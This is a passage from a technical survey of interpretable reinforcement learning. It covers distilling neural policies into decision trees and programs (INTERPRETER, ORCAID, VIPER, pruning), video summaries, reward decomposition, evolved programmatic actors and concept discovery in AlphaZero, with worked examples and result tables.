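The programs were slower than the network but handled new tracks and failing sensors better. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the network crashed every time, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished. When the two sensors that the programs rely on failed half the time, the network covered 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and the program covered 1,976. The programs also steered more smoothly. On that track, the standard deviation of the steering was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. Because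 of these differences, the programs are a poor description of how the network drives, even though they drive better in some respects.

The paper also published programs for three classic control tasks. Engelhardt and colleagues implemented the printed programs, ran each for 100 episodes, and could not reproduce two of the three results. The Acrobot program averaged −93, between the −84 and −127 published for two versions of the search. The CartPole program averaged 47 on a version of the task with a maximum of 200, against published returns of 183 and 143. The MountainCar program scored −200, the lowest possible. Engelhardt and colleagues suspected a misprint and swapped its actions, but it still averaged only −163, against the published −108 and −144. They did not rerun the search, so the fault may lie in the printed programs. They also did not check the racing results.

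### Trees written out as Python

INTERPRETER, from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, needs no sketch. It copies agents trained with standard algorithms, including deep Q-networks and PPO (an actor-critic method), into Python programs.

Its trees use a restricted form of oblique test. Before fitting, the method adds the difference between every pair of features to the data, and an ordinary tree learner then tests one feature or one difference at a time. In Pong, for example, a test can check the player's height minus the ball's height.

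The number of differences grows quickly with the number of features. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 features, which would give 14,706 pairs. The method first removes features that never change, leaving 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, some games exhausted the computer's memory.

INTERPRETER then runs DAgger for ten rounds of 10,000 steps each. It regularises the trees by capping the number of leaves, and keeps the tree with the highest return. Like VIPER, it can also use a value function to give more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. This made no clear difference in the experiments. Finally, it turns each test into an "if" statement and merges redundant branches. The whole process takes a few minutes.

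Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games, using object positions read from the console's memory instead of pixels. Trees restricted to single features performed far worse than the network in these games. Tennis was too hard for any tree of up to 64 nodes. In the physics engine MuJoCo, the trees matched the network on the simulated robots Half Cheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, which have to stay upright on two legs and one leg respectively.

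The programs are easy to change, as two examples from the paper show. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward comes mostly from shooting enemies. The original program brought a diver to the surface in only 18.6% of cases. Adding one line that sends the submarine up whenever the first diver's coordinate is above zero raised this to 98.5%. In Pong, one test in the program used the opponent's height, which is 99.9% correlated with the ball's. Replacing it with the ball's height kept the program working in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

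No outside experts took part in these edits, but nineteen machine-learning practitioners compared Pong policies from four methods and gave INTERPRETER the highest scores for explainability, interpretability and trust. They rated the policies by reading them, so the study doesn't show whether they could have predicted the agent's actions or found the faulty test themselves.

Some of the tests are also hard to interpret. For example, one test in the printed Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. The result may help predict the network's action, but it has no obvious meaning in the game, unlike the difference between two heights, which is a distance.

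### Rules for continuous actions

A leaf in an ordinary tree holds one fixed action. This suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot's motor can take any value within a range, and a tree can only imitate a smooth change in force with a long staircase of leaves. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, put a linear formula in each leaf instead. Their method works in seven steps:

1. Run the network, record the states and rescale every feature to lie between 0 and 1.
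2. Group similar states into clusters and keep only the centre of each, so that thousands of near-duplicates count once.
3. Pick centres at random, add a little noise to their continuous features and query the network for its action in each resulting state.
4. Split the states in two with a hyperplane, which is a test on a weighted sum of features. Try many hyperplanes through randomly chosen states, and refine the best one with an evolutionary search if its error is still too large.
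5. Repeat the split within each part until a linear formula fits well, too few states remain or the tree reaches its depth limit.
6. Drop features that barely affect a formula, and merge neighbouring leaves if one formula fits them both.
7. Run the copy in the environment, collect the states where its action is far from the network's, and use them to add data and refit. Stop when no large disagreements remain or the return falls.

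To score a split, the method fits a separate linear regression on each side and calculates

error = (n_left / n) · MSE_left + (n_right / n) · MSE_right

where n counts states and MSE is the mean squared difference between the formula's action and the network's. The best split is therefore the one that leaves two regions where the network behaves almost linearly.

The following rules are a complete policy for the pendulum task. Here x and y give the pendulum's position, w is its angular velocity, and the output is the torque.

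```
C0:  0.24*y + 0.97*w >= 0.60
C1:  0.19*x + 0.41*y + 0.89*w >= 0.87
C2: -0.30*x + 0.39*y + 0.87*w >= 0.33

C0 and C1:           -4.94*x - 4.66*y + 6.07
C0 and not C1:       -1.11*x - 1.04*y - 1.41*w + 3.47
C2 and not C0:        2.54*x - 1.05*y - 1.55
not C0 and not C2:    2.74*x + 3.20*y - 2.80
```

This is short enough to work through by hand, while the ordinary tree that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compare it with has more than 200 lines. The shorter version still takes effort to understand, because each condition combines position and speed, and the inputs are rescaled, so a reader has to convert the thresholds back to physical units.

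Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other learners on nine control tasks. Ordinary trees hold one action per leaf. Cubist, an older rule learner, uses linear formulas but tests one feature at a time. RuleFit adds rules as extra terms to a single linear formula. All four used DAgger. Each cell below gives averages over nine runs for the return as a percentage of the network's, the test error in thousandths, and the model's size, counted in numbers and conditions.

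| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 98 / 17 / 24 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 97 / 22 / 49 | 82 / 36 / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 95 / 21 / 250 | 60 / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 | 79 / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 82 / 8 / 27 | 78 / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 | 7 / 43 / 94 |
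| Reacher | 80 / 3 / 457 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 | 42 / 8 / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 | 87 / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper | 89 / 51 / 720 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 86 / 46 / 850 | 85 / 77 / 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 | 46 / 81 / 721 |

ORCAID's clearest advantage is that its models are smaller than Cubist's on all nine tasks. They usually get a similar return, though Cubist's is noticeably higher on Swimmer and Half Cheetah. The paper also claims that ORCAID represents the network's policy more accurately than the methods it is compared with. In the paper's table, ORCAID has a lower error than ordinary trees and RuleFit on most tasks, but Cubist has a lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine and ties with it on another.

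The Half Cheetah model is small only in relative terms. It contains more than 3,000 numbers and conditions, not far below the 4,610 parameters of the CartPole network in the first section, so nobody is likely to read it as a whole. Its return is also uncertain, since the paper's detailed results give 84% for the same depth instead of 78%.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues assessed readability by having six language models score the policies on 15 questions. The models generally rated ORCAID above ordinary trees and Cubist, but it tied with each on Hopper. The researchers left comparing these scores with human judgement to future work, so the scores are weak evidence that people would find the rules easier to follow.

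Without the final DAgger step, the return of a depth-two model on Swimmer fell from 90% to 72% of the network's, and adding a level of depth raised it only to 73%. On Pendulum, the return did not change. The noise added in the third step probably supplies enough unfamiliar states for a simple task but too few for a robot with several joints.

### Copies that outscore the network

The trees of Engelhardt and colleagues matched or beat the network they copied on six of seven tasks at some depth of ten or less. They also had far fewer parameters. The Lunar Lander tree that solved the task has 31, against 9,797 for the network, and the CartPole tree has 7, against 9,155. The network figures are somewhat inflated, because 4,545 of the CartPole network's parameters belong to the critic, which is not used to choose actions after training.

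Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that the networks divide the state space in needlessly complicated ways and that a small tree smooths out some of their mistakes. The results on the continuous version of MountainCar fit this account. A tree with a single test averaged 94.22, against 93.46 for the network, and deeper trees, which copied the network more closely, scored nearer to it. But the gain is tiny, and in the standard version the single-test tree did slightly worse than the network, at −104.11 against −101.22.

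Selection may also explain part of the advantage. In each round, the procedure fits ten trees to the network's actions and favours the one that earns the highest return in the environment.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, rely even more on reward. They start with INTERPRETER's fitting method and allow up to 1,024 leaves. These large trees did about as well as the network on several tasks. Both had a return of 355 on Swimmer, and on CartPole the tree had 488 and the network 500. The trees fell well short on harder tasks, with 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on Half Cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d. On Lunar Lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, which Ringer and Tokic think may be because the network overfitted.

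Their main pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then measures the return again. If the return has dropped too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately, which isolates the nodes needed to keep the return up. It also merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action.

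Two settings control how far the return may drop. The tolerance δ limits the loss in one step, and the stability factor φ sets a floor for the whole process. For a tree with an original return of R₀ > 0, the minimum for step i is

R_min = min( max( Rᵢ₋₁ − δR₀, φR₀ ), R₀ − δR₀ )

For example, suppose the original return is 500, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8. The first cut must leave a return of at least 475. If the tree then scores 480, the next cut may lower the return to 455. Later cuts may lower it further, but never below 400, so the small losses can add up to as much as 100.

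In CartPole, one step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. The continuous version of Lunar Lander gave a less regular picture:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree did better than the 126-leaf tree and kept 78% of the network's return with about 3% of the original leaves. The returns vary so much that small differences between neighbouring steps mean little, but the overall reduction in size is large. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better, and note that a larger tree with clearer features might be easier to read.

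### Whether a surrogate explains the network

All these methods produce something a person can read, but it is less clear what the reader learns about the network. Engelhardt and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues for building readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Nearly all the methods in this section fit a tree, rules or a program to the network's actions in a finite set of states, and ignore how the network computes those actions. Orfanos's exact translation avoids this limit by using the network's weights, but it is only practical for tiny networks.

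A copy that agrees with the network in the sampled states may still differ from it in others. DAgger reduces these differences in the states the copy visits, but the network might visit different states. Pruning can increase the differences again because it removes the least-visited branches first. If it removes a branch that covers a rare emergency, the average return may hardly change, but the tree no longer shows what the network would do in that emergency.

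The copy may also choose the same action for different reasons. Two readable CartPole policies show how easily this can happen. One is the one-line program from the first section. The other is a single-test tree by Engelhardt and colleagues, which pushes right when

4.904·f0 − 0.1829·f1 + 19.1497·f2 + 1.5203·f3 > −0.0003

Both reach the maximum return of 500, and both push right in the example from the first section, where the cart is rolling right under a pole that leans slightly right. Their reasons are quite different, as the terms show when positive numbers favour Right:

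| Feature | One-line program | Single-test tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0 | 0 |
| Cart velocity | +1.05 | −0.09 |
| Pole angle | +0.33 | +0.96 |
| Pole angular velocity | −0.46 | −0.30 |

The cart's velocity is the main reason for the push in the program, but it counts slightly against the push in the tree. Engelhardt and colleagues could even set the velocity's weight in the tree to zero without changing the return. Using the tree to explain the program would therefore give the wrong reason for the push, even though both choose the same action.

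INTERPRETER reports a similar case from copying a human expert's rule for fertilising maize into a program. According to the paper, the expert applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose the same amounts with 100% accuracy, but its tests compare nitrogen with days since planting, grain weight and biomass. Several of these quantities change together as the crop grows, so a tree can reproduce a fixed schedule without testing the date directly. The paper presents the program as an interpretation of the expert's rule, but the rule is simpler and uses only the date.

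The path through a distilled tree explains the tree's action by listing the tests the tree made. If the original network may depend on other features, using the path to explain the network's action requires further evidence. A language model that turns the tree into prose has the same problem, because its text can describe the tree correctly and still be wrong about the network.

Measuring fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate's actions match the network's, partly addresses the worry about unsampled states, provided the test includes rare and dangerous states as well as typical ones. Return, which Engelhardt and colleagues use to measure fidelity, is not a substitute, because a tree that clearly outscores its network must be acting differently somewhere. Surrogates can also match the network's actions equally well on average and earn different returns. In the ORCAID results on Inverted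 Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same average error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's return and Cubist 69%.

A tree that matches the network's actions in every ordinary state may still base them on different features. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent are 99.9% correlated, so a tree that tests the ball's height could agree with the network about as well as a tree that tests the opponent's. To tell which height the network uses, an engineer has to break the correlation, for example by freezing the opponent and comparing the network's actions with each tree's.

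Another reply is to replace the network with the surrogate, so that the policy in use is also its own explanation. Engineers can then edit the program, as in Seaquest, which would be pointless if the network stayed in control. However, performance can drop. In the pruning study, it fell slightly on Swimmer, but Half Cheetah lost close to half its return. Replacing the network also doesn't help an investigator who has to explain what a network has already done.

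Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used surrogates to find weaknesses in networks controlling Swimmer, a jointed robot with a symmetrical body. A rule that works when the robot bends one way should also work when it bends the other way, so they took rules from the surrogate, mirrored their conditions, and made the network follow the mirrored rules wherever they applied. This raised the return in 61% of cases, by up to 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry. A surrogate with a single split was often enough to find such a weakness. The surrogate does not have to be faithful for this use, because the evidence comes from running the network with and without the mirrored rule.

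## Explanations that draw on a value function

Plain imitation counts every wrong action as one mistake, whether the pole in CartPole is nearly upright or about to fall. A policy alone gives only an action in each state, while a value function shows how much expected reward the agent would lose by choosing another, and therefore which mistakes are worse.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that improves on DAgger and fits a decision tree to a trained network. VIPER also needs the network's Q-function, which it uses to give more weight to states where a wrong action would reduce the expected return most.

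Suppose the tree π controls the agent for one step in state s and the network then takes over again. The expected loss of return is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

where V and Q are the network's values. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over the states the tree visits, equal the tree's total shortfall against the network. To see why, imagine that the tree starts each episode and the network takes over after k steps. Delaying the handover by one step costs exactly the loss in the state reached at that point. Delaying it from the start of the episode to the end adds up all the losses and leaves the tree in control throughout.

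A standard tree learner only counts right and wrong answers, so VIPER uses an upper limit on the loss instead. If the tree agrees with the network, the loss is zero. If it disagrees, the loss is at most the cost of the worst action:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

In each round of DAgger, VIPER draws a new training set from all the states collected so far, with probabilities proportional to w(s), and fits the tree to this set. A state where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward appears many times in the set, so errors on it count more when the tree is fitted.

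For example, take two states with two actions each and a network that always picks the action with the higher value.

| State | Best Q | Other Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 |

State B gets 80 times the weight of state A. Suppose the data contain 50 states like A and one like B, and a small tree has to get one group wrong. Plain imitation would misclassify B, because that is one mistake instead of 50. VIPER would misclassify the 50 states like A, because their combined weight is 5 and B's is 8. This is also better for the return, which falls by 5 instead of 8.

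With more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much value a mistake loses. If state A had a third action with a value of 2, the state's weight would rise to 8, even if the tree only confused the two good actions.

A corridor example in the paper shows why matching the network's actions can be a poor goal. The network's policy goes left and turns just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turn, but it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns a reward less than one point smaller than the large one. The exact loss ℓ favours the second policy. VIPER's weights would not favour it, because nearly every state has an action that forfeits the whole reward, which makes the weights almost equal.

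### Smaller trees and what they prove

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks. In toy Pong, a wall replaced the opponent. The CartPole agent had to move the cart to the right as well as balance the pole.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
| CartPole | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
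| Half Cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree for Atari Pong took the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as input, while its network took the screen image. The researchers also measured how large a tree each method needed to reach a given return in Pong.

| Return in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

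The benefit of using Q-values may depend on the setting. INTERPRETER, the tree-fitting method in the previous section, did not clearly benefit from them. This may be because its trees can compare two features in one test, which left less to gain. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. Weighting cannot help much if no small tree can represent the network's behaviour, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly in such cases. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

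A tree with 769 nodes is hard to read as a whole, but its main purpose was verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy has some property. A tree divides the states into regions with simple boundaries, so a standard solver can check all of them.

In toy Pong, the researchers tried to prove that the tree never misses the ball. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. Ordinary testing had not revealed this, because the tree had earned the maximum return when they ran it. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the fault, and the solver then proved that the repaired system never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

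The network did not fail in the situation where the tree failed, so the fault came from copying the network into a tree. A proof about the tree therefore does not guarantee anything about the network, and engineers who want the guarantee have to use the tree as the controller.

The CartPole proofs are narrower. One uses a simplified linear model of the physics to show that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. Another concerns stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal rather than only avoiding failure. Neither the network nor the tree that copied it was stable, despite their perfect returns. The researchers could prove a tree stable only after copying a controller from control engineering instead, and the proof covers only states within 0.03 of the goal on every feature.

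In Atari Pong, it took under three seconds per state to measure how far the inputs could change before the decision tree chose a different action. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Choosing scenes by the same difference

HIGHLIGHTS, the video-summary method from the first section, uses almost the same formula for a different purpose. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

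I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, then V(s) = max Q(s, a), and importance equals VIPER's weight. In the example above, state B would appear 80 times as often as state A in VIPER's training data, and a HIGHLIGHTS video would show B rather than A. The two numbers differ if the agent sometimes takes a worse action. For example, if the agent chooses the better action in B 90% of the time, then V(B) = 9.2, the weight is 7.2, and the importance is 8.

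In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm worked as follows:

1. Run the agent for 50 episodes and calculate the importance of each state.
2. Keep the five most important states so far, and replace the least important one whenever a better candidate appears.
3. Save a clip of 40 states around each choice, including ten that follow it.
4. Ignore the next 50 states after each choice, so that clips do not overlap.

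The most important states can all look alike. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they might be five narrow escapes from the same ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This lets less important but different scenes stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested both versions with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents without seeing the scores, chose one to play for them, and earned ten cents for each correct choice.

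In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when participants compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. The opening clips were misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

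In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The two methods did not differ significantly on the easier comparisons. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both experiments. In the second, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out.

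These results show that the clips help people judge which agent is better, an easier task than predicting what an agent will do. HIGHLIGHTS has since become a standard baseline. *From Actions to Words*, for example, compares it with written summaries.

Newer methods take more account of the viewer. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) models what a viewer would infer from each demonstration and chooses demonstrations that convey the policy. Its basic inference procedure takes a lot of computation because it recalculates Q-values at every iteration. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets viewers request the kind of scene they want, and compares this with fixed summaries in a debugging task on a simulated highway.

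### Splitting the value by its source

A large gap between two Q-values shows that the choice between the actions matters, but not which rewards account for the gap. Reward decomposition shows this by splitting the reward into named parts and learning a separate Q-function for each. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

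If the reward is a sum of parts c, then so is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For each part, the explanation subtracts the second action's value from the first's. The following invented values are for a spacecraft that is about to land and can fire its main engine or do nothing.

| Source of reward | Fire | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −8 | −20 | +12 |
| Landing bonus | 70 | 61 | +9 |
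| Speed penalty | −6 | −11 | +5 |
| Fuel cost | −15 | −2 | −13 |
| Distance to the pad | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Total | 51 | 42 | +9 |

The agent fires the engine because the total is higher by 9. With many reward types, a full table can overwhelm the reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, the disadvantages add up to 17. The advantage from the crash penalty alone does not exceed this, but adding the landing bonus brings it to 21.

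The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make both reasons necessary. Without the landing bonus, only the 12 points from the crash penalty would remain, and the fuel penalty of 13 would outweigh them. The reader therefore learns that the agent fires to avoid a crash and land safely, despite the fuel it uses.

This only works if each part describes what the agent will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, learns each part as if the agent cared about nothing else. One part may then assume that the agent will go for the gold next, while another assumes that it will go for the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the highest total value in the next state:

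a⁺ = the action with the largest Σ Q_c(s′, a)

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

They prove that this converges to the correct value for every part when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold.

In a gridworld with cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure, the HRA agent reached the square below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate values for gold and treasure predicted extra gold after every action except taking the treasure, which would end the episode. They also predicted that the agent would still get the treasure later, so waiting always had a higher value than taking it.

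In Lunar Lander, the decomposition showed that agents that landed well were mostly following shaping rewards, small rewards that designers add to speed up learning. Near the pad, speed and distance influenced the choice far more than the risk of crashing. The researchers also found large positive values for parts of the reward that can only be negative, and traced them to errors that the training algorithm had amplified. The total Q-value would probably have hidden this problem.

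In these case studies, experts examined their own agents. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bar charts of the parts, alongside saliency maps, with non-experts and found that the charts contributed to people's understanding.

The method needs an environment that provides the parts of its reward separately, and an agent with a value function for each part. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the method to many actor-critic algorithms, whose critics can learn these separate values. Saulières also describes work by Rietz and colleagues that combines reward decomposition with a hierarchical policy to explain both the overall policy and single actions.

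### Programs that improve under a critic

A value function can also guide the search for a readable policy when there is no trained network to copy. In *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024) start from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with two critics, and replace the actor network with a program. The critics start untrained, so the method needs no policy or value function in advance.

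The programs evolve through a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, combines them and changes them at random. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Let the best program control the agent, and train the critics on what happens.
2. After every 128 steps, take a batch of states and the program's actions in them.
3. Adjust each action slightly in the direction that the critics rate more highly. Repeat this up to 50 times, but stop if the actions move too far from the originals.
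4. Run the genetic algorithm to find programs that produce the improved actions, with a bonus for programs that use more of the state's features.

The critics provide the target, so the search itself needs no additional episodes. An ordinary genetic algorithm would have to run every candidate in the environment to measure its return.

In the test, the agent had to navigate to the bottom-left corner of a 1-by-1 square without entering a forbidden area in the centre. Over five runs, the method reached returns comparable to TD3's and needed about a tenth as many interactions as the ordinary genetic algorithm. TD3 with a neural network learned faster still.

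After simplification, one of the printed programs reads:

```
x_step = -cos(cos(y))
y_step = -abs(cos(max(cos(-sqrt(y)), x)))
```

Anywhere in the square, both formulas give values between −0.86 and −0.54. The environment multiplies these values by 0.1, so the agent always moves down and to the left by 0.05 to 0.09 in each direction.

Deproost and colleagues report that this program tends to avoid the forbidden area, but the code contains no test for it. An agent that starts at (0.9, 0.9) and follows the printed program enters the area on its fifth step. A reader can work this out with a calculator, which is an advantage over a network. But the nested cosines don't express a strategy a person would recognise, and Deproost and colleagues say that a better choice of operators would make the programs easier to interpret.

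### Chess plans taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the value of each position, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for ideas in AlphaZero that human players do not already have.

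They began with positions where the search rated one line of play clearly above the others. They compared this line with lines that had lower value estimates or that the search had visited less often, leaving out pairs that were too similar. They then recorded the network's internal activations along both lines and looked for a concept vector, a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the activations stays higher along the chosen line. The method keeps as many weights as possible at zero so that each vector captures one idea.

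Schut and colleagues then kept a vector only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if examples of it helped another AI agent play similar positions better. They searched layers 19 and 23 of the network, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did.

The reader sees chess positions with AlphaZero's continuations, because the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue their attack on the king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which the paper describes as the only way to keep the advantage.

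Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, took part in the study. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and finally tried new positions. Their choices matched AlphaZero's more often after they had studied its moves. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

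Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and practice could partly explain their improvement over their earlier results. Matching AlphaZero's moves also does not prove that the players used the same concept as the network. Still, the study tests whether people can use an explanation in new situations, which is more demanding than asking whether they find it clear.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a related pattern in another grandmaster-level chess network. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. This fits the idea that strong play relies partly on concepts people have not named, although the deeper layers may also represent familiar concepts in a form the test missed.

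### Missing and mistaken values

When an agent has only a policy, and so no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead, as it did in toy Pong and CartPole. If two actions have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the logarithms differ by 4.6, while probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 give a difference of only 0.08. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) similarly describes a measure of state importance based on the scores a policy network gives its actions.

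These numbers measure how strongly the network prefers an action, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose. A network can strongly prefer one of two equally good routes, which would make the choice look critical. An engineer could instead train a critic on the finished policy, but the critic would need data on actions that the policy rarely takes. Reusing the critic from the policy's own training does not always work either, because many critics estimate only V, and the weight also requires the value of the worst action.

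Estimated values can also be wrong. Amir and Amir suggest that their summaries were less useful for the weaker agents partly because those agents had less accurate Q-values. An agent that has not learned that a situation is dangerous will not rate it as important, so the summary may leave out a scene the viewer needs. Amir and Amir propose combining the estimates of several agents to reduce this risk.

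Wrong values can still explain an action correctly. The HRA agent chose its actions by their values, and it walked into the wall because those values predicted gold. The same explanation was false as a forecast, because the agent never got the gold. Values are a less reliable explanation of why an actor-critic agent acted. The critic influences the policy during training but does not choose the actions afterwards, so its values may disagree with the policy.

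Amir and Amir note that importance may make little sense when an agent has many actions to choose from, because it would never consider the worst one. In a state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50, the importance is 60, although the agent's only realistic choice is between two nearly equal actions.

Even accurate values only partly explain why an agent chose an action. Reward decomposition can show which part of the reward the choice depended on, but only as finely as the designer divided it. CartPole's only reward is one point per step, so there is nothing to split. The Q-values would show that pushing left under a pole falling to the right is a serious mistake, but not that the pole's angle makes it serious. To find that out, an engineer would need a method that divides the value among the state's features, such as the Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues use.

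## Learning a readable policy from reward alone

Copying a network gives the learner a correct action for every state, but it also ties the readable policy to a target it may be unable to reach. The case against using an oracle policy has four steps:

1. A small tree or program may be unable to represent what the network does.
2. In that case, the program that agrees with the network most closely may not be the one that earns the highest return.
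3. An engineer who wants a good readable controller cares about its return, not its agreement with a network.
4. The engineer should therefore search for the program with the highest return directly.

Orfanos credits this argument to Qiu and Zhu and calls the mismatch between networks and programs a representation gap. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* shows its effect in FrozenLake, a gridworld where an agent has to cross a frozen lake. On a 12×12 grid, the teacher's policy often passes through the right-hand side. A tree with few leaves cannot reproduce the whole policy. VIPER's tree never reaches the right-hand side, yet it uses some of its leaves to choose actions there. A tree optimised for return uses its leaves on squares it visits. In theory, imitation becomes optimal with enough data, but only if the student can represent the teacher's whole policy.

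Readable policies are hard to search for because a program's structure can't change gradually. Neural networks learn through gradient steps, which are small changes to their parameters that raise the return, but adding a branch to a program is a discrete change. The methods below handle this in different ways, though all of them still need a grammar or a tree format, usually a generic one with "if" and "else", tests on the state's features, and simple actions.

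### Correcting a program with a network

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, developed PROPEL, which alternates between improving a policy as a network and turning it back into a program:

1. Start with a program, such as a simple hand-written controller.
2. Keep the program fixed and train a network to add a small correction to each of its actions. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where π is the program, f is the network and λ limits the size of the correction.
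3. Use DAgger to fit a new program to the combined policy.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

For example, if the program outputs an acceleration of 0.6 in a bend and the network learns from the reward to subtract 0.1, the next program is fitted to output 0.5 there. If the grammar cannot express this, the correction is lost, but the next round starts from the program that was fitted. The teacher, which is the program plus the network's correction, therefore stays close to the student program, unlike a network trained separately. VIPER and the program search in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* are special cases of this method that fit a program to a finished network only once.

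Verma and colleagues prove that over T rounds the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best program by an amount of order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

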